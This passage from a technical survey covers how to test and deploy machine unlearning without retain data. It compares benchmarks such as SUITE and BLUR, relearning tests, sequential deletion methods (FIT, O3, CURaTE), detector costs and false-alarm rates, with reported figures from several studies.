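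A practitioner can claim an (ε, δ) certificate for a linear classifier on fixed features if the owner saved the Hessian, derived the constants and added the full amount of noise. The claim should state ε and δ, because they determine how strong the guarantee is. With surrogate data, the certificate also depends on an upper bound on the total variation distance, and a practitioner who only estimated that distance should say so.

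Nobody can currently prove that a language model unlearned with a forget-only method is close to a retrained model. The practitioner can report which tests the model passed and how the method compared with retraining on a smaller or artificial version of the task. A stronger claim is possible if the unwanted data affected only a separate component, such as an adapter trained on one customer's files. Deleting that adapter restores the base model exactly and requires no retain data, as long as no other component was trained on the same files or on the adapter's outputs.

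## Checking what was forgotten and what was kept

Without a certificate, an unlearned model has to be tested, and missing retain data make testing harder. Nobody can build the retrained model, so the practitioner doesn't know which scores to aim for. On MUSE's news articles, the retrained model still scored 33.1 for knowledge of the forget set, so a score of zero indicated over-forgetting. The practitioner also has no held-out sample of the original data, so a hospital that has deleted its letters can't measure how well the model still handles letters. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who present the benchmark BLUR, point out that even an owner with all the data may be unable to build the right retrained model, because it can be impossible to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples.

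The practitioner can still run the original model and compare its answers with the unlearned model's on any prompts they may lawfully use, even without knowing the correct answers. In BLUR, the score is the share of words in the original model's answer that reappear in the same order in the unlearned model's answer. It should be high on retain prompts and low on forget prompts. But this score counts the original model's mistakes as correct, and harmless rewording lowers it, so questions with known answers are better where it is practical to write them.

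Testing the original model can also show how it responds when it has no information about a subject. Peleg and colleagues asked their models about things nobody could know, such as the currency of Thalvoria, a country that doesn't exist, to find out how each model naturally declines to answer. A practitioner could similarly ask the original model about invented people. If it produces fluent guesses about them, but the unlearned model produces gibberish about the person to be forgotten, the method has probably changed the model more than forgetting requires.

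The practitioner should write the test questions before unlearning starts, keep them out of the training data, and run the original model on them first, because a question it already gets wrong can't reveal a loss. The checks then cover, in order, forget questions, neighbour questions, general benchmarks, fluency and refusals, and relearning. The relearning test comes last and needs a copy of the model because it changes the model it runs on.

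### Forget questions in several wordings

SUITE, the benchmark that Peleg and colleagues published in July 2026, is a good model for the first two checks. It covers four real topics, including the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials, with 25 facts to forget about each. Three kinds of question test every fact:

- A direct question names the topic, for example by asking how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart.
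- A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, here by asking which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
- An indirect question describes the topic without naming it, for instance as the disaster of January 1986.

Each question has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model does not reveal it in response to any of the 15.

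A model fails this check if it withholds a fact under one wording but reveals it under another. When Peleg and colleagues used RMU to train a model on direct questions alone, it revealed only 4% of the facts in reply to direct questions. When the test also included indirect questions, it revealed 80%, and it answered every reverse question. For models trained on all of SUITE's data, questions in French or Spanish and role-playing prompts added at most two percentage points to the share of facts revealed.

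Strict scoring also counts lucky guesses. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer on each of 15 variants, and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one correct guess is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Real guesses are less varied, so the true figure is lower, but zero is not always the right target. Testing the model in the same way on facts about invented people gives a rough estimate of the guessing rate.

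### Neighbour questions at graded distances

SUITE sorts neighbour questions into 16 tiers by closeness. Tier 0 questions are about the subject the forget topic belongs to, such as the year of the shuttle Challenger's first flight. The next tiers cover similar subjects, such as the Columbia disaster, and later tiers cover less closely related accidents and space missions. Three further groups contain questions in the same form as a forget question but on a different subject, questions that share a word with the forget set (such as the depth of the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the seabed), and general knowledge questions.

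To see what this adds, Peleg and colleagues built a narrower dataset modelled on an earlier benchmark. It has only direct forget questions and retain questions from tiers 1 to 5, and its retain test consists of reworded training questions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the narrow dataset to forget the Challenger disaster, then scored the results with both tests. Among the methods, PDU treats unlearning as constrained optimisation, and JensUn trains the model towards a short refusal. All figures are percentages.

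| Method | Narrow test: facts known | Narrow test: retained | SUITE: facts known | SUITE: tier 0 | SUITE: tiers 6–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 27.7 | 100 | 44 | 47.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 44.9 | 16 | 0 | 18.8 |
| NPO | 16 | 76.5 | 96 | 16 | 38.0 |
| PDU | 12 | 46.4 | 92 | 12 | 34.0 |
| RMU | 4 | 26.1 | 100 | 0 | 44.8 |
| JensUn | 0 | 26.9 | 12 | 0 | 43.2 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 24.1 | 4 | 0 | 43.2 |

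SUITE shows that gradient difference retained the least of any method on distant topics, although it looks best on the narrow test, where it removes every fact and improves retention. NPO has the highest retention on the narrow test only because it trained on the answers to those questions. RMU goes from nearly complete forgetting to none.

Four methods failed on Tier 0, leaving the model unable to answer any of the questions about the shuttle itself, though most of them did little harm to distant topics. An average over all the neighbour questions would hide this failure, so the practitioner should report each tier separately.

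A single word can also cause this damage. After training on the narrow dataset, most models failed a question about the letters in the word "Challenger". RMU's answers broke down whenever the word had a capital letter, but not when it was in lower case. Hu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they replaced a wrong option in MMLU questions with a term from the hazardous documents. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while NPO's fell by less than a percentage point.

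BLUR also includes prompts that combine a forget question with a harmless one. After gradient ascent was used to unlearn Harry Potter material, the model's overlap with the original model's answer to the harmless question fell from 0.311 when that question was asked alone to 0.142 in the combined prompt. Hu and colleagues attribute such drops to unlearning, but they give no overlap score for the original model on combined prompts, and that model might also do worse when asked two questions at once. A practitioner should run both models on the combined prompts.

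### Better questions for training as well as testing

SUITE also has a training set, which includes tiers 0 to 10 and examples from each of the other groups. The table compares models trained on this set with models trained on the narrow dataset, all evaluated on SUITE's test. Each entry gives the percentage of facts still known, then the percentage of retain questions answered correctly. The original model scored 100 and 51.1.

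| Method | Narrow training set | SUITE training set |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 16 / 23.8 | 4 / 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 / 40.8 | 12 / 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 / 39.5 | 36 / 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 / 46.9 | 100 / 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 / 45.7 | 0 / 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 / 47.1 | 0 / 50.5 |

Forgetting improved for every method except RMU, and retention improved for every method except NPO, whose one-point loss could be noise. Some of the gain must come from training on the kinds of question used in the test. But the indirect questions and tiers 11 to 15 never appear in training, so the models did not simply learn the test's format.

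This result matters to anyone without retain data because creating the retain questions required no part of the original training corpus. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, generated the questions, and people checked them. Generated questions can therefore work in the retain loss itself, at least when the neighbouring facts are public knowledge. The GUARD experiment had left open whether they could.

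Results are much worse when unlearning uses only the forget data. Peleg and colleagues ran UNDIAL with no retain loss at three learning rates. At the middle rate, the model still revealed every fact it was meant to forget under at least one wording, while its score on retain questions fell from 51.1% to 32.2%. At the highest rate, it still revealed 68% of the facts and retained almost nothing. They did not test SHRED or FLAT.

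JensUn++, their own method, trains the model towards a refusal that begins with "Unfortunately". It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint, which has an upper limit. On retain questions, the same divergence keeps the model close to its original predictions. Two additions do most of the work:

- In half of the training examples, the refusal starts at once. In the others it follows part of the original answer, so the model learns to stop even after it has begun to reveal the fact. Without this, 48% of the facts leaked under some wording, although the training loss was almost zero.
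- The method multiplies the forget loss by the size of the retain gradient divided by the size of the forget gradient. This prevents the forget loss from dominating early in training, when the model still matches the original on the retain set.

After the Llama model had forgotten all four topics in turn, its answers revealed 3% of the facts, compared with 14% after unlearning with JensUn, the next best method. Its retain score fell from 53.2% to 51.6%. These are strong results, but the same group designed the benchmark and the method, and chose each method's settings based on its scores on the Challenger topic.

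### How many questions are enough

A small set of neighbour questions gives an imprecise score. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a 60% accuracy score is 0.4 percentage points on 14,000 questions, about the size of MMLU, and 3.5 points on 200 neighbour questions. The true accuracy usually lies within two standard errors of the measured score, or about 7 points either way for the smaller set. SUITE's tier 0 has only 25 test questions per topic, so a score of 44% has a standard error of 10 points, and a drop from 44% to 36% would mean only two fewer correct answers.

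Comparing the two models question by question makes much better use of a small set. Suppose the original model gets 120 of 200 questions right and the unlearned model 110:

| | Unlearned model right | Unlearned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 106 | 14 |
| Original model wrong | 4 | 76 |

If the models had answered two separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the 5-point drop would be 4.9 points, and the drop could easily be chance. On the same questions, only the 18 changed answers matter. With b answers lost and c gained, the standard error is

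√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(18 − 0.5) ÷ 200

or 2.1 points. The drop is now 2.4 standard errors. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only 3% of the time.

Pairing helps because some questions are hard for both models and others are easy for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out. The benefit shrinks as the models disagree on more questions. With 50 answers lost and 40 gained, the drop would still be 5 points, but its standard error would be 4.7 points. Fifteen wordings of one question don't count as 15 independent questions, because a model that has lost the fact will tend to fail them all.

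### General benchmarks and ordinary text

A general benchmark should show whether unlearning damaged the model's broader abilities. Unlearning fails this check if the score drops by more than the paired standard error. But a benchmark can detect a loss only if the original model does better on it than chance. In *Forgetting-MarI*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) give an example of what can go wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older model with 774 million parameters, on a Harry Potter book and had it unlearn a tenth of the sentences. They compared gradient ascent and other methods with their own, which is meant to remove only the information that the forget set adds to the retain set.

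Gradient ascent scored highest on MMLU, with 25% against 23% for every other method. But its perplexity on WikiText was about 2 × 10⁴³, while the other methods scored between 30 and 35. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A value of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. The gradient ascent model assigned effectively no probability to ordinary English.

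The 25% on MMLU is chance level, and GPT-2 Large scored 23% before any unlearning, so it had shown no measurable ability on this test that unlearning could remove. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, gradient ascent reduced accuracy from 46% to 24%. When Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a Llama model that scored 30% on MMLU before unlearning, gradient ascent came last.

Practitioners should therefore measure perplexity on public text as well as benchmark accuracy, and compare both with the original model's results. They should be equally cautious with combined scores, as SHRED's utility breakdown on TOFU showed.

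### Fluency and refusals

A model can choose the right option in a multiple-choice test and still write badly, so the next check uses longer answers. One measure that takes little compute is the original model's perplexity on the unlearned model's text. In BLUR's hazardous-knowledge test, this perplexity was 1.4 for the original model's own answers to harmless questions and 108 for those of the model unlearned with gradient ascent. Repetitive text can have low perplexity, so evaluators also need to count repeated phrases.

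Another language model can judge a larger number of answers. Peleg and colleagues used one to check for gibberish in their Llama model's replies to forget questions after it had unlearned the four topics. The judge flagged 84% of the replies when the unlearning method was gradient difference, 77% with JensUn, 25% with NPO and none with JensUn++. People who checked 278 of these verdicts disagreed with four.

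The judge was much less reliable when it had to choose the better of two answers. Reversing the order of the answers produced a conflicting verdict in 55% of pairs, excluding those the judge called a tie both times. Peleg and colleagues therefore counted a win only when the judge chose the same answer in both orders.

The practitioner should count refusals separately for questions about the forget set, each tier of neighbour questions and unrelated questions. Refusals that become more common as questions get closer to the forget set are a sign of over-forgetting. An accuracy score counts both wrong answers and refusals as errors, but they have different causes. A refusal suggests that the model has learned to avoid the topic, which training on more neighbour questions may correct.

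How the model should answer the forget questions is less clear. Hu and colleagues note that a stock refusal differs from what a retrained model would give and may reveal that something was removed. But fluent wrong answers about real people can be harmful. In one of Peleg and colleagues' examples, a model unlearned with gradient difference answered a question about a living person with invented allegations of a crime. For requests about real people, a refusal is probably safer, even though it departs from the retrained model's behavior.

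### The relearning test

A model that passes all these checks may still contain the content and have only stopped producing it. Hu and colleagues tested for this by briefly fine-tuning unlearned models on text that did not contain the answers to the forget questions. The table shows results for gradient ascent, measured by overlap with the original model's answers. For Harry Potter, the closely related text was about the character, and the loosely related text was about wizards and magic in general. The filler was Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin placeholder text.

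| Content to forget | After unlearning | Closely related text | Loosely related text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Hazardous knowledge | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| Famous people | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that relearning raised the score in every case, but in their figures for famous people, relearning on filler lowered it for all three methods they tested. Closely related text clearly raised the score, though some of the increase may come from restored fluency, since common words also count towards the overlap. Checking whether specific facts have returned is therefore a better test.

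A model fails this step if it recovers facts that were not in the fine-tuning text. After unlearning with JensUn++, the model revealed none of the Challenger facts before relearning and 16% afterwards. Without the word "Unfortunately" at the start of the refusal, the figures were 8% and 48%. Such a small change in wording can't by itself remove more knowledge, so the forget questions alone would be a misleading measure of how durable the unlearning is.

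Ideally, a retrained model would show how much recovery to expect from a model that never learned the facts. One substitute is to fine-tune the unlearned model on a tenth of the forget set and test it only on the other nine tenths. Unless facts in the two parts can be inferred from each other, training on one part should teach the model little about the other. Another substitute is to fine-tune the unlearned model on invented facts of the same kind and measure how quickly it learns them. If it relearns the forgotten facts faster than it learns the invented ones, it probably still had traces of them.

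### Relearning a class without its data

For image classifiers, a relearning test is possible without any real images for the fine-tuning. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, published one in September 2026 that needs only the unlearned model's parameters and the name of the forgotten class:

1. Generate random lists of numbers in the format of the model's embeddings, and pass them directly to the final layer.
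2. For each retained class, collect a large pool of the samples that the layer assigns to it.
3. Keep the samples with the highest confidence under their assigned label. They help preserve the retained classes.
4. Take the samples with the lowest confidence and relabel them as the forgotten class.
5. Train only the final layer on both groups, then test whether the model recognises real images of the forgotten class.

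The low-confidence samples lie near the boundaries between classes and need not resemble the forgotten class. For one training step of size η, the contribution of the relabelled samples raises the forgotten class's average score, relative to a retained class, by approximately

η × (average relabelled sample · average real embedding of the forgotten class)

The class therefore starts to return if the two averages point in broadly the same direction. The proof covers only that first step and includes an error term, so experiments are needed to check whether the class fully returns.

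The table shows results averaged over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, each forgotten in turn by a ResNet-18 network. SCRUB, SalUn, Bad Teacher and DELETE are unlearning methods for classifiers.

| Model | Forgotten class: before test (%) | Forgotten class: after test (%) | Retained classes: before (%) | Retained classes: after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 32.7 | 95.2 | 92.4 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 33.2 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
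| SalUn | 8.4 | 80.9 | 94.2 | 89.6 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1 | 96.2 | 92.4 | 88.2 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 90.8 |

Before the test, a model unlearned with DELETE looks almost identical to a retrained one. Afterwards, the model recognises the forgotten class about as well as it did before unlearning. DELETE evidently changed the final layer's decisions but left the images of that class grouped in the embeddings.

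The retrained model's 32.7% shows that some recovery is normal, because features learned from other classes can also separate a new one. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the retrained model's relearning score, which combines how well the forgotten class is recovered with how well the others are preserved. Without a retrained model, only an extreme result is informative, and what counts as extreme depends on the dataset. In retrained models, no CIFAR-10 class recovered beyond 54%, but one CIFAR-100 class reached 80%. The owner of a small classifier could train a substitute for the retrained model on surrogate images that exclude the forgotten class.

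The last step also needs some real images of the forgotten class, so it can't be used where possessing them is illegal. A class that this test fails to recover may still be recoverable by other means. When DELETE removed five CIFAR-100 classes at once, the test recovered none of them, but an earlier attack that uses five real images of each class restored 39% accuracy. If a few images can be lawfully obtained, the practitioner should run that attack too.

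## Answering deletion requests as they arrive

Most unlearning experiments remove only one forget set, but a deployed service keeps receiving deletion requests, and each one applies to a model that earlier requests have already changed. The service must also act promptly, sometimes without the earlier forget data, which the owner may have had to delete. It can keep changing the weights in small steps, or leave them unchanged and intercept prompts about the forgotten content. Interception is faster and needs no retain data, but it leaves the content in the model.

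### How small losses add up

Suppose a service receives 300 deletion requests in a year, and each unlearning run preserves 99% of what the model should keep. Running once per request would leave 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Processing the requests in monthly batches would leave about 89%, if a large batch did no more harm than a single request, which is optimistic. Batching also leaves the information due for deletion exposed until the next run.

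The service could avoid this compounding by going back to the original model each time and unlearning all the requests so far in one run. But the company would have to keep every earlier forget set, and people who asked for deletion may object to that. SHRED's test over successive requests also relied on earlier forget examples.

In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how the damage accumulates. They sent 300 deletion requests, one at a time, to language models with 6 to 14 billion parameters. Earlier studies had typically stopped before the tenth request. Each request covered one of 600 fictitious records generated by GPT-4o: profiles of people, imitation research papers and code, and harmful text such as rumours. The models had first learned all 600 records, while a reference model learned only the 300 to be kept.

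To score forgetting, they combine the probability, wording and token accuracy of the model's output on the forget set into one number, F, and compare it with the reference model's number:

forgetting score = 1 − |F ÷ F of the reference model − 1|, or zero if that is negative

If the reference model's number is 0.40, an unlearned model scores 0.75 whether its own number is 0.30 or 0.50, so forgetting too much lowers the score as much as forgetting too little. The retention score uses the same formula for the records that should stay. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-chat after 300 requests. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems.

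| Method | Retain data | Forgetting | Retention | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 47.3 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 0.02 | 0.03 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | No | 0.52 | 0.46 | 36.6 | 5.8 |
| Gradient difference | Yes | 0.77 | 0.72 | 41.0 | 20.0 |
| NPO with a KL retain term | Yes | 0.89 | 0.82 | 42.7 | 21.2 |
| FIT | For some requests | 0.94 | 0.98 | 47.0 | 26.4 |

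Gradient ascent reduced the model's MMLU score to near random guessing and its arithmetic score to zero. Gradient difference, which also trains on retain data, avoided much of this damage, but the model still lost six points on MMLU and more than a quarter of its GSM8K score.

With gradient difference, retain data did almost nothing to protect Llama-3-8B-Instruct on some tests. MMLU accuracy ended at 24.6%, against 67.0% for the reference model, and GSM8K accuracy ended at 1.1%, against 76.4%. The same model scored 68.7% on CommonsenseQA, so a service that monitored only that test would have missed the collapse. A service therefore needs to repeat several different tests as deletion requests accumulate.

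### Choosing a different update for each request

FIT, the method of Xu and colleagues, handles each request in three stages:

1. Split the request into chunks and compare each with the earlier requests, using an embedding model. If a chunk closely resembles an earlier one, check how much the loss on the request changes when the chunk is left out. Skip the chunk only if the change is small.
2. Measure how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the request's input embeddings. Use an aggressive method, such as training on random labels, for the least sensitive requests, NPO for the middle group, and NPO with a KL retain term for the most sensitive.
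3. Switch off each layer in turn, measure how much the loss on the request changes, and train only the quarter of the layers with the largest changes. In a 32-layer model, that means eight layers.

Stage 1 is needed because repeated requests with similar wording keep lowering the probability of the same ordinary words. The loss check is meant to catch cases such as "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob", which look alike but contain different private facts. GPT-4o rated the sensitivity of the text that the filter removed at 1.5 to 2 on a five-point scale, so some of it may still have been sensitive. A service that skips part of a request should test whether the model has forgotten that part.

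The choice of method in stage 2 contributes the most. On Llama-3-8B, the full system scored 0.73 for forgetting and 0.71 for retention after 300 requests. Without this adaptive selection, the scores fell to 0.14 and 0.07. Training without the chosen layers gave 0.40 and 0.48, and removing the filter gave 0.66 and 0.63.

These results don't show how FIT would perform without retain data, because FIT uses a retain term for the most sensitive requests. The filter also needs a record of earlier requests. It could work from stored embeddings instead of the text, but an embedding of someone's private record may itself be personal data.

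An attacker can also flood a continuing service with deletion requests, forcing repeated updates until the model breaks. Xu and colleagues compare this to a denial-of-service attack. Verifying who is asking and grouping duplicate requests would make this harder.

Companies often round a model's weights to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, which can also undo some of the unlearning. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, an original weight of 2.31 and an unlearned weight of 2.33 both become 2.3, and that part of the change disappears. After rounding to four bits, FIT had the best forgetting score of the methods compared on Llama-3-8B. A service should run its forget questions on the rounded model that its users will get.

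### O3: an adapter that switches on for matching prompts

O3, the method of Gao and colleagues, leaves the original weights frozen and puts the unlearning in a low-rank adapter. A detector estimates how closely each prompt resembles the forgotten data and controls how strongly the adapter acts. Neither part uses retain data. When a request arrives, O3 works as follows:

1. Train the adapter to give a refusal to each forget question or, for multiple-choice questions, a randomly selected option. All requests share one adapter, and training continues from its latest version.
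2. During this training, add a penalty that discourages the new request from using the same directions in parameter space as the previous one.
3. Train a detector on 80% of the forget examples. It consists of RoBERTa-large, a small language model, with its own adapter for this request. Training hides 15% of the tokens in each example and teaches the detector to represent the incomplete text much like the complete version and unlike other examples.
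4. At every layer of the detector, measure how far each example lies from the average forget example and how similar it is to the nearest one. Fit a sphere around the resulting lists of scores.
5. When a user sends a prompt, run it through the detector for every past request. Convert its distance from each sphere into a weight, and apply the adapter with the largest of these weights.

If a layer normally computes Wh from its input h, and the adapter consists of two small matrices A and B, the output in step 5 becomes

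Wh + w × ABh

The value of w controls how strongly the adapter acts, from 0, where the original model is unchanged, to 1, where the adapter acts at full strength. The remaining 20% of the forget examples help set this scale, because the detector's scores on unseen examples differ from its scores on training data.

The penalty in step 2 is 0.1 times the sum of squared dot products between the columns of the old and new versions of A. If an old column is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.036. A new column of (0, 1) would have no penalty. On CLINC150, the customer-request test, removing the penalty lowered accuracy on the retained categories from 97.0% to 21.8%. On ScienceQA, removing it changed accuracy by only one point.

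Step 5 needs checking before anyone implements it from the paper. The printed formula is

w = sigmoid(10 × (1 − |p − p′|))

where p is the prompt's position in the distribution of distances for forget examples, from 0 to 1, and p′ is the position of its mirror image on the other side of the centre. For a typical forget example, p and p′ are about equal, which gives w = 0.99995. For a prompt far away, they differ by 1, which gives sigmoid(0) = 0.5. The adapter would therefore act at half strength even on completely unrelated prompts. Accuracy on world facts in TOFU stayed at exactly the original 86.3% after the first two requests, which suggests that the code may do something else.

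### What O3 achieved

On TOFU, O3 both forgot more and preserved other knowledge better than methods that had a full retain set. After three deletion requests, the model answered 15.5% of questions about the data to be forgotten correctly, down from 85.3%. Accuracy on questions about other invented authors fell from 85.8% to 84.9%, and accuracy on real authors and world facts barely changed.

The advantage grew with the number of requests. Gao and colleagues divided 5% of the TOFU authors into five requests and compared O3 with SOPO, the refusal-training method, which used retain data:

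| Method | Forget questions, after request 1 (%) | After request 5 (%) | Other invented authors, after request 1 (%) | After request 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPO | 24.4 | 54.2 | 84.2 | 75.2 |
| O3 | 13.0 | 17.0 | 85.7 | 85.2 |

On ScienceQA, accuracy on the forget questions ended at 9.3%. These questions have at most five options, so guessing would give at least 20%. A retrained model would therefore not score this low. If the model always picks a valid option, that option is usually wrong, so someone could use its answers to rule out wrong options.

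CLINC150 was harder for O3, which reduced accuracy on the first group of customer requests to 10.3%, but the figures after the second and third deletions were 50.5% and 40.6%. The cause may be similar to loss of plasticity, a decline in a model's ability to learn new tasks as it trains on a long sequence of them. The penalty that separates requests can contribute to the problem. When Gao and colleagues doubled its weight on CLINC150, accuracy on the forget set rose from 35.0% to 51.2%.

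A moderately larger adapter improved forgetting, but a very large one made it much worse. In a separate test on ScienceQA, accuracy on the forget questions after the fourth request was 16.3% with matrices of the usual rank, 8, 5.8% with rank 32, and 46.7% with rank 128. At rank 128, it had been 13.2% after the first request. The penalty adds up over every pair of columns, so it may have become too strong at the highest rank.

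The owner could protect earlier deletions more strictly by saving a Gram matrix of the activations from past forget requests and projecting each new update away from those activations, as null-space projection does for retained text. The owner could then delete the texts. But each request would use up some of the directions available for later updates. If each used 20 new directions in a layer with 4,096, about 200 requests would leave no room for further changes.

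How well O3 keeps working over many requests depends on the model. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, its forgetting score between 60 and 300 requests fell from 0.87 to 0.64 on Llama-2-7B-chat and from 0.93 to 0.64 on Llama-3-8B, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 on Yi-6B. Each score covers all the requests up to that point, whereas Gao and colleagues do not make clear whether their later scores include earlier requests. Xu and colleagues attribute some of O3's weakness to detector errors. Interference between requests in the shared adapter could be another cause.

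### What the detector costs

Gao and colleagues report that O3 adds 5.6% to computation at inference and 11.6% to storage, but the computation figure appears to cover only one detector. RoBERTa-large has about 355 million parameters, so by the rule of two operations per parameter, one pass takes about 710 million operations per token, which is close to the reported detection cost of 709 million.

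Every prompt has to pass through the detector for every past request, so 300 requests would require about 213 billion operations per prompt token, 16 times what the 7-billion-parameter model needs to read that token. Gao and colleagues suggest running the detectors in parallel, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. They also suggest using the main model's own embeddings for detection, which they estimate would cut the added computation by 95%. Those embeddings might also help in long conversations, where a small detector can fail to link "she" to someone mentioned ten messages earlier.

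Grouping several people's requests under one detector would reduce the number of passes. On ScienceQA, O3 still worked when each request combined two subjects, such as biology and physics. But a later correction to one person's request might require retraining the detector for the whole group, and retraining might need forget data that the owner no longer has.

### CURaTE: comparing prompts with a list

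CURaTE, a method by Bae and colleagues, handles deletion requests without training when they arrive. It turns each forget question into an embedding and adds it to a list. It then embeds every prompt and finds the most similar entry on the list. If the cosine similarity between the prompt and that entry reaches a threshold, the user gets a stock refusal. Otherwise the unmodified model answers.

The training happens once, before deployment, and uses neither the forget set nor the retain set. Bae and colleagues start with questions from a public collection such as Natural Questions, and have a language model write two variants of each, a paraphrase and a misleading variant that looks similar but means something else. For "Where was the violinist born?", these might be "What is the violinist's birthplace?" and "Where was the violin invented?" The language model also writes a misleading variant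 of the paraphrase. Each original question therefore yields three training pairs, one matching and two non-matching.

For two questions whose embeddings are a distance d apart, the loss is

½d² for a matching pair, and ½ × max(0, m − d)² for a non-matching pair

The margin m is the distance beyond which non-matching questions no longer add to the loss. With m = 0.5, a non-matching pair has a loss of 0.08 at distance 0.1 and no loss at distance 0.6. Training therefore pulls paraphrases together and concentrates on separating non-matching questions that are easily confused.

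Bae and colleagues tested CURaTE on the RETURN benchmark with deletion requests from 30 people, three at each of ten stages. They paraphrased the test questions, because exact copies would be trivial to match, and added harmless questions that resembled the forget questions. They report that CURaTE forgets better than existing methods and preserves other knowledge almost perfectly.

The preservation result follows largely from the design. Any prompt the filter doesn't flag goes to the original model, so only false alarms can lower the score. The design also makes missed prompts more serious, because the model still has all the information. The trained embedding model missed 7% of relevant questions.

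Comparing each prompt with a list of stored questions also takes far less computation than running hundreds of detectors. With 6,000 questions and embeddings of 768 numbers each, the comparisons take about 9 million operations per prompt, less than a thousandth of what a 7-billion-parameter model uses to process one token.

However, CURaTE needs a suitable list of questions. A person who asks for deletion may supply only a name or a web page, and someone then has to work out what users might ask. The reverse and indirect questions in SUITE are the difficult cases. A filter that recognises "Where does Jane Smith live?" may not recognise "Who lives at 12 Mill Lane?" The filter also checks only the prompt, so a harmless request for a list of local residents could still produce her address. Checking the model's answer as well would catch some of these cases but add computation and delay.

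### Keeping a record of what to forget

To keep blocking information about someone, an interception system has to remember something about that person. The three methods store different things:

| Method | What the owner keeps after a request | Added work for each later prompt |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | A record of earlier forget text for the filter | None |
| O3 | A detector, and representations of the forget examples at each layer | One more detector pass |
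| CURaTE | An embedding of each forget question | One more comparison per question |

Replacing text with its embedding does not safely delete it. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of short passages word for word from the output of a widely used embedding model. An owner should therefore restrict access to the list, store as little as possible, and keep the private answer out of the stored question.

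Keeping such a record has a precedent. The UK's data protection regulator advises companies to keep a suppression list of people who object to direct marketing, because a company that deleted every trace of them might contact them again. It is less clear whether the same reasoning covers detailed questions about a person's private life. O3 stores much more than a name, since its detector has learned from the forget examples.

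### False alarms at scale

A small error rate affects many answers in a large service. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of unrelated prompts, it will alter 10,000 answers out of a million unrelated prompts. If it also catches 930 of 1,000 prompts about forgotten content, more than nine in ten of the 10,930 prompts it intercepts will have nothing to do with a deletion request.

Benchmarks can hide this problem because relevant questions make up a much larger share of the test than of real use. The trained embedding model from CURaTE did better in testing, where only 10% of the questions it flagged were unrelated. That percentage would rise sharply in a service where almost every prompt is unrelated.

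False alarms also become more common as requests accumulate. O3 uses the largest weight from any of its detectors, so a false alarm from one detector can alter an answer. If each of 300 detectors wrongly flagged 0.01% of unrelated prompts, and their errors were independent, about 3% of unrelated prompts would be flagged. To keep that share at 1%, each detector could wrongly flag only about one in 30,000 unrelated prompts. Detectors for similar people will often wrongly flag the same prompts, which would make the overall share somewhat smaller.

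Establishing such low rates takes a lot of testing. Even if 3,000 unrelated prompts produce no false alarms, the tester can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 0.1%. The service should therefore also sample real prompts, where the law permits, and give users a way to report mistaken refusals. A false alarm may be harder to notice with O3, because the adapter can give a wrong answer instead of a refusal.

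### The objection that the knowledge is still there

The main objection to O3 and CURaTE is that anyone who bypasses the filter gets the original model. Xu and colleagues criticise O3 for this, because its unchanged base weights could allow the information to return. Bae and colleagues aim only to keep the information out of the model's answers. They call this behavioural unlearning, as distinct from parametric unlearning, which changes the weights.

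Gao and colleagues reply that removing the knowledge from the weights is often unnecessary and impractical. Even if a company has changed a closed model's weights, users can't tell whether it is running the original model or the unlearned one. Zero-knowledge proofs and other cryptographic methods could in principle verify that every answer came from the promised system, but they would apply equally to O3. For open models, Gao and colleagues suggest that the developer train the next version without the unwanted data, and that users who need frequent deletions could use O3.

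The argument for O3 is strongest on efficiency and on limiting the damage that builds up in the model over repeated deletions. It is weaker on verification, which the paper leaves for future work. Even proof that the company ran O3 would show only that the filter was in use, not that the model had lost the information.

The relearning test also keeps O3's detector and adapter in place. After brief fine-tuning on related science questions, O3's accuracy on unseen questions from the forgotten subjects rose from 14.0% to 17.7%, while SOPO's rose from 27.9% to 58.2%. This is good evidence that O3 keeps working after further training under that condition. But someone who has the files can remove both components and recover everything without any training.

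How much the objection matters therefore depends on who controls the model. A company that hosts its own model can pass every prompt through the filter, so interception may be an adequate first response to a deletion request. The company still has to protect the weights from theft and attach the filter to every copy, including those its employees use. A filter makes it harder to extract personal data through the public service but doesn't stop someone with direct access to the weights, so interception may not satisfy a legal duty to erase.

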